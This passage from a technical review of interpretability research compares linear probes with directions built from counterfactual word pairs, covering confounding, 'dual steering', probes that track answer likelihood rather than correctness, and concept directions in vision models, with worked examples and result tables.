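Kiho Park replied to an earlier version of the criticism, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. Park wrote that the plot of joy and sadness was made without estimating a vector for joy. Estimating one from the critics' own word lists gave a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness. It also gave a cosine of 0.68 between sadness and the difference "sadness minus joy", which the critics had labelled as at right angles. The 0.68 refutes the label but does little to answer the broader objection,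 since two unrelated vectors of equal length would give 0.71. The 0.22 is more informative because it is about ten times what chance would produce in Gemma, and it is positive, presumably because joy and sadness are both emotions. Park also conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to a revised paper, which added the random-parent and shuffled-vector controls.

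Lee and colleagues judge that the objection weakened the group's claims about right angles, and this seems correct for the 27 word-pair concepts. Unrelated directions would also have produced most of the nearly right angles. Some of the exceptions may arise only because the word pairs share a word. The directions for "add"/"adds" and "add"/"adding" both subtract the vector for "add", so they would be related even if every word vector were random.

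The objection does not explain why the differences between paired words line up for a single concept, since differences between random vectors would not. It also does not make the steering vectors less useful. If whitening puts nearly everything at right angles, a vector computed this way will disturb few other concepts, whether or not training produced those right angles. A concept defined by pairs can also be steered in both directions, because each pair includes the opposite. The intervention theorem holds for negative amounts too, so subtracting the male⇒female vector favours the male word in each pair. The critics' worry that treating opposites as unrelated makes this impossible may apply to separate "joy" and "sadness" vectors.

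Vectors that are not at right angles give better evidence that the angles reflect meaning. Park and colleagues compared WordNet categories with a common parent, such as mammal and bird. These categories share no words, so overlap could not make their vectors artificially similar. The category vectors remained clearly similar after whitening when computed from Gemma's real word vectors, but were nearly at right angles when the word vectors were shuffled.

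## How the definition differs from one based on probes

A linear probe and a direction built from counterfactual pairs can both score a context by how likely the next word is to be French. Park and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that the two scores can differ because a probe learns anything in its training texts that helps it predict. If French text is disproportionately about men, a probe for French can also measure sex. A direction built from pairs such as "king"/"roi" and "queen"/"reine" avoids this because sex stays the same within each pair.

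### What a probe picks up from its training texts

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each context has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. x₁ is 1 for French and −1 for English, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. x₂ is exactly 1 if the text is about a man and −1 if it is about a woman. Half the contexts are French, and the text is about a man in 80% of the French contexts and 20% of the English ones.

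The best possible probe adds up the evidence from both numbers. If the noise follows the usual bell curve, x₁ contributes 2x₁ to the log-odds of French. A man contributes log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and a woman contributes −1.39. So

log-odds of French = 2x₁ + 1.39x₂

and the probe's weights are (2, 1.39). It gives sex a large weight because doing so improves prediction. This probe classifies 89% of contexts correctly, against 84% for a probe that has only x₁. But if we test both on texts where men and women are equally common in each language, the first probe falls to 79% and the second stays at 84%.

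Pairs of contexts that differ in language but agree on sex have an average difference of (2, 0), so the direction is (1, 0). Sex drops out because both sides contain the same mix of men and women. If we skip the pairing and subtract the average English context from the average French one, we get (2, 1.2), so this common recipe for steering vectors has the same problem as the probe.

The probe is still correct, because when x₁ is 0 and the text is about a man, the text has an 80% chance of being French. The probe estimates how likely French is given everything in the vector, whereas the direction from pairs is based on comparing "roi" with "king" with the rest of the word's meaning held fixed. The probe is better for sorting documents that resemble its training texts, but worse for changing the language without changing the sex.

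Park and colleagues tested whether a direction built from word pairs can work as a probe. They computed a French⇒Spanish direction from French words and their Spanish translations, then took its dot product with LLaMA-2's context embeddings of random-length passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. As they predicted, the dot product tended to be negative for French passages and positive for Spanish ones. The male⇒female direction did not separate the two languages.

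This is a fairly easy test. The score is proportional to the average log-odds of the Spanish word against the French word over all the pairs, so a positive score only means that LLaMA-2 tends to give Spanish words a higher probability than their French translations. Any competent model should do that after Spanish text. The group didn't train a probe on the same passages or use texts in which language and sex were correlated. So the experiment shows that the direction works as a probe, but it doesn't test whether it avoids the confounding that affects trained probes.

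### What probes can do that pairs cannot

A probe needs only labelled texts, so researchers don't have to find single-token words that differ in exactly one respect. It also works for concepts without an opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Lee and colleagues point out that a dot product with some vector can measure how strongly the bridge is present even if nobody can name its counterfactual.

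Probes also work in the middle of a network, where many concepts seem easiest to find. In the evidence Lee and colleagues collect, probing and steering for sentiment and toxicity work best in the middle layers and less well after that, and probe performance for times and places levels off about halfway through. One study of truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal and several other behaviours found that both probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. By contrast, researchers have found nonlinear representations most often in the last layer. There is no settled explanation, but one plausible reason is that the last layer mainly has to select the next word, which may have little to do with whether a whole answer is truthful.

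The theorems of Veitch's group cover only the last layer, so they can't justify these middle-layer probes. Lee and colleagues also object that the 2024 formalization leaves out the ordinary trained probe. A trained probe learns its weights and offset from labels, while the measurement theorem fixes the weights at the direction given by the pairs. The theorem describes a trained probe only if the learned weights match that direction, and in the example above they don't.

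Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. At the last layer, a direction built from the output words must measure something the model uses, because its dot product with λ is a log-odds of the output. This isn't guaranteed in the middle of the network, so they believe that a definition that unifies measurement and intervention at the last layer can't serve as a general definition.

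Their sketch of how to unify the meanings at other layers illustrates the difficulty. If v is used both to read a vector h and to steer it, adding αv to h raises the reading v·h by α times the squared length of v. This is true at any layer of any network, but it doesn't tell us whether the output changes. More usefully, they propose that every claim of linearity should specify the model, layer, concept and test data, and whether it is about forming a representation or using it.

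### Probing for a latent concept

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines the causal definition with probing. It also treats a concept as a latent variable between the context and the next word, but it locates the concept with LEACE, which uses labelled examples to find and remove the part of a vector that a linear classifier could use to predict the concept.

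A probe is an unreliable test of whether a concept has been removed from a model's representation. Suppose a model uses only two verb forms, the plural "walk" 30% of the time and the singular "goes" 70% of the time. One axis of its vectors encodes singular or plural, and the other encodes whether the verb is "walk" or "go". If we delete the first axis, the second still reveals the number perfectly, because "walk" is always plural and "goes" is always singular. A probe would recover all 0.88 bits of information about number, and we would wrongly conclude that we had deleted the wrong axis.

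To avoid this, Guerner and colleagues combine the concept part of one context's vector with the remainder of the vector from another, independently chosen context. This breaks the link between verb and number, but it also creates vectors that real text would never produce. They then measure how much information the model's next-word probabilities contain about the concept.

Guerner and colleagues tested verb number in English, grammatical gender in French and four kinds of opinion in restaurant reviews, using versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2. On a scale where 1 is perfect, deleting the concept part removed 0.64 of the information on average, and the concept part alone preserved 0.50. Changing the concept part controlled verb number in both models but not French gender. They could not tell whether the shortfall came from confounding in LEACE's training data or from concepts that aren't encoded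 linearly. Their causal measure is a better test, but it is still applied to a direction found from correlations.

### Using pairs to judge a probe's side effects

Veitch's group gave probes a larger role in its 2026 paper on softmax geometry. Park and colleagues assume that a good probe is already available and ask how to raise its output with the fewest side effects. Counterfactual pairs used to supply the direction, but here they define what should stay fixed, which is the total probability of each pair and the probability of each neutral word.

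The paper criticizes the group's earlier test of success, which checked the log-odds between chosen words. It notes that "logit differences are not probabilities" (a logit is a word's score before the softmax). Words outside the chosen pairs can gain or lose probability even when all the log-odds being checked are as intended.

We can see this by adding the neutral word "friend", with the vector (0.5, 0.5), to the four-word model of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". At λ = (0, 0), each of the five words has probability 0.20. The earlier steering vector, (1, −1), still leaves the odds of French against English unchanged within each pair, but it cuts "friend" from 0.20 to 0.06:

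| Added to λ | Female share of paired words | "king" + "queen" | "roi" + "reine" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| (1, 0), the probe direction | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| (1, −1), the earlier steering vector | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Park and colleagues propose *dual steering* as a remedy. Let φ(λ) be the average of all the word vectors, each weighted by the probability that the model gives the word. Ordinary steering adds the probe β to λ. Dual steering instead looks for a new λ whose average word vector has moved by a multiple of β:

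φ(λ_new) = φ(λ_old) + tβ

This vector changes the output probabilities the least among all vectors that give the probe a chosen value. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The group proves that dual steering also changes the off-target probabilities least if the probe's reading exactly determines the probability of the concept and the female share is the same in every pair. The second condition fails in the chess example, where "queen" is likely but "woman" isn't.

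Dual steering can still change the probability of "friend", even though it changes it as little as possible. In the five-word model, it also gives (1, −1), because no two-entry vector can raise the female share to 0.88 and change "friend" less. Suppose every word vector has a third entry, 1 for "friend" and 0 for the rest. The 2024 conditions allow any third entry in the steering vector, because they concern only paired words. Dual steering selects (1, −1, 1.43), which keeps "friend" at 0.20 and moves probability only from the male words to the female ones.

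In practice, the group takes many small steps, each in the direction

Δλ ∝ Cov(γ | λ)⁻¹ β

where Cov(γ | λ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The 2024 recipe for steering vectors has the same form but weights every word in the vocabulary equally. The new matrix depends on the prompt and changes as the probabilities change, so the path curves. If the model is nearly certain that the next word is "father" or "uncle", the matrix contains almost no variation between male and female, and the formula breaks down. The group adds a small constant to the matrix to get past such points.

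The language experiments used Gemma-3-4B with text from the web and more than 300 word pairs. In one, the prompt ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the group tried to change the next verb to the third person. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", whereas ordinary steering moved much of it to the word "to" partway through. The group also steered the caption "a photo of one cat" from cat to dog in MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images. With ordinary steering, the top result for part of the path was a picture of both a cat and a dog. Dual steering moved the probability from pictures of cats to the corresponding pictures of dogs.

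Across the concepts tested, dual steering better preserved the total probability of the pairs, the off-target probabilities and the ranking of off-target words. Some of this advantage is built in, since the method minimizes a quantity closely related to the second measure. The advantage also held when the first condition failed, which is more informative. At the same probe reading, dual-steered vectors typically gave the target concept a lower probability than ordinary contexts did.

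Ordinary steering sometimes did nearly as well, particularly when the probe was the difference between average context embeddings. Both kinds of probe in these experiments were differences of averages, so the results don't directly cover fitted classifiers. Dual steering also can't correct a confounded probe. With the weights (2, 1.39) from the first example, it could raise the probe's reading partly by making the text more about men.

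### Correct answers and likely answers

Confounding may be a practical problem for probes of whether an answer is correct, because models usually give correct answers more probability than wrong ones. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate correctness from probability in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They define an answer's *basin mass* as the total probability of all the ways the model could arrive at that answer.

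Two probes for correctness were trained on pairs of right and wrong answers, labelled by the same rule. One probe was trained on pairs in which the model strongly preferred the right answer, and the other on pairs in which it strongly preferred the wrong one. The experiment covered four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families and three sets of questions, on science, social bias and safety. The baseline picked the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. On new questions, the first probe beat the baseline in all twelve combinations of model and question set, and the second did worse than the baseline in all twelve.

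More strikingly, they trained probes on pairs of *wrong* answers, labelled only by which one the model found more likely. These probes still picked the right answer on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-choice science questions, far more often than the baseline did:

| Model | Baseline | Probe trained only on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56% | 81% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56% | 70% |
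| Gemma-3-12B | 65% | 83% |

A probe can therefore appear to detect correctness when it has learned only the model's preferences. However, the baseline is rather weak. It scores the text of each answer, whereas the probes learned from the model's preferences in a multiple-choice format, and that format may better reflect the model's knowledge.

To steer Gemma-3-4B, Yu and colleagues built a vector by averaging the differences between right and wrong answers. Adding the vector favoured whichever answer the model already gave the higher probability, right or wrong. But they had built it only from questions where the model already favoured the right answer, so correctness and likelihood were confounded.

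These results don't show that models have no direction for correctness. On arithmetic word problems, where Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote out its reasoning, the probe trained on questions whose right answer was more likely chose correctly 78.7% of the time. The probe trained on questions whose wrong answer was more likely still chose correctly 70.7% of the time, which would be surprising if it had learned only to prefer unlikely answers. A test closer to the idea of counterfactual pairs would match right and wrong answers to which the model assigns equal probability. Even then, the last-layer theorems wouldn't predict the result, because these experiments probe and steer intermediate layers.

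### One boundary, several directions

A probe can also succeed when a concept has no single direction. For example, an image model might represent the change from two to three by increasing the first entry of its vectors for handwritten digits, but the second entry for raised fingers. A probe that adds the two entries can tell two from three in both kinds of picture, even though the two changes are in perpendicular directions.

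Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, looked for this pattern in the final-layer vectors of 46 image models. They used the Veitch group's definition, which requires the differences within counterfactual pairs to be parallel. They tested ten kinds of change, including two⇒three, clean⇒dirty and young⇒old, and compared each change across several kinds of picture. Two and three, for example, appeared as handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres.

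Two photographs almost never differ in exactly one respect, so the pairs are approximate. Within each kind of picture, Sonthalia and colleagues matched images from the two classes to minimize the total distance between the paired vectors. They then measured the cosine between each pair's difference vector and the average difference vector of either the other pairs of the same kind or pairs of another kind.

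Within one kind of picture, 99.1% of the tests found more agreement than random pairs would give. Between kinds, only 52.2% did:

| Change | Within one kind of picture | Between kinds |
|---|---|---|
| dog⇒horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| young⇒old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| two⇒three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| dry⇒wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |

As in the LLaMA-2 tests, the 99.1% mostly shows that the two classes are separated, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison between kinds is a harder test, but passing it doesn't mean that the directions are parallel. For two⇒three, a CLIP-type model, trained to match images with captions, passed for every combination of kinds, but with cosines of only 0.08 to 0.29. A model trained to classify images failed in 8 of the 12 combinations.

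Sonthalia and colleagues also used a direction from one kind of picture as a probe to classify another kind, with five images per class to set the threshold. For the three changes they plotted (two⇒three, clean⇒dirty and foggy⇒sunny), the probe was more accurate in models whose directions agreed more across kinds of picture. A probe's high score on handwritten digits would not have been enough to identify those models.
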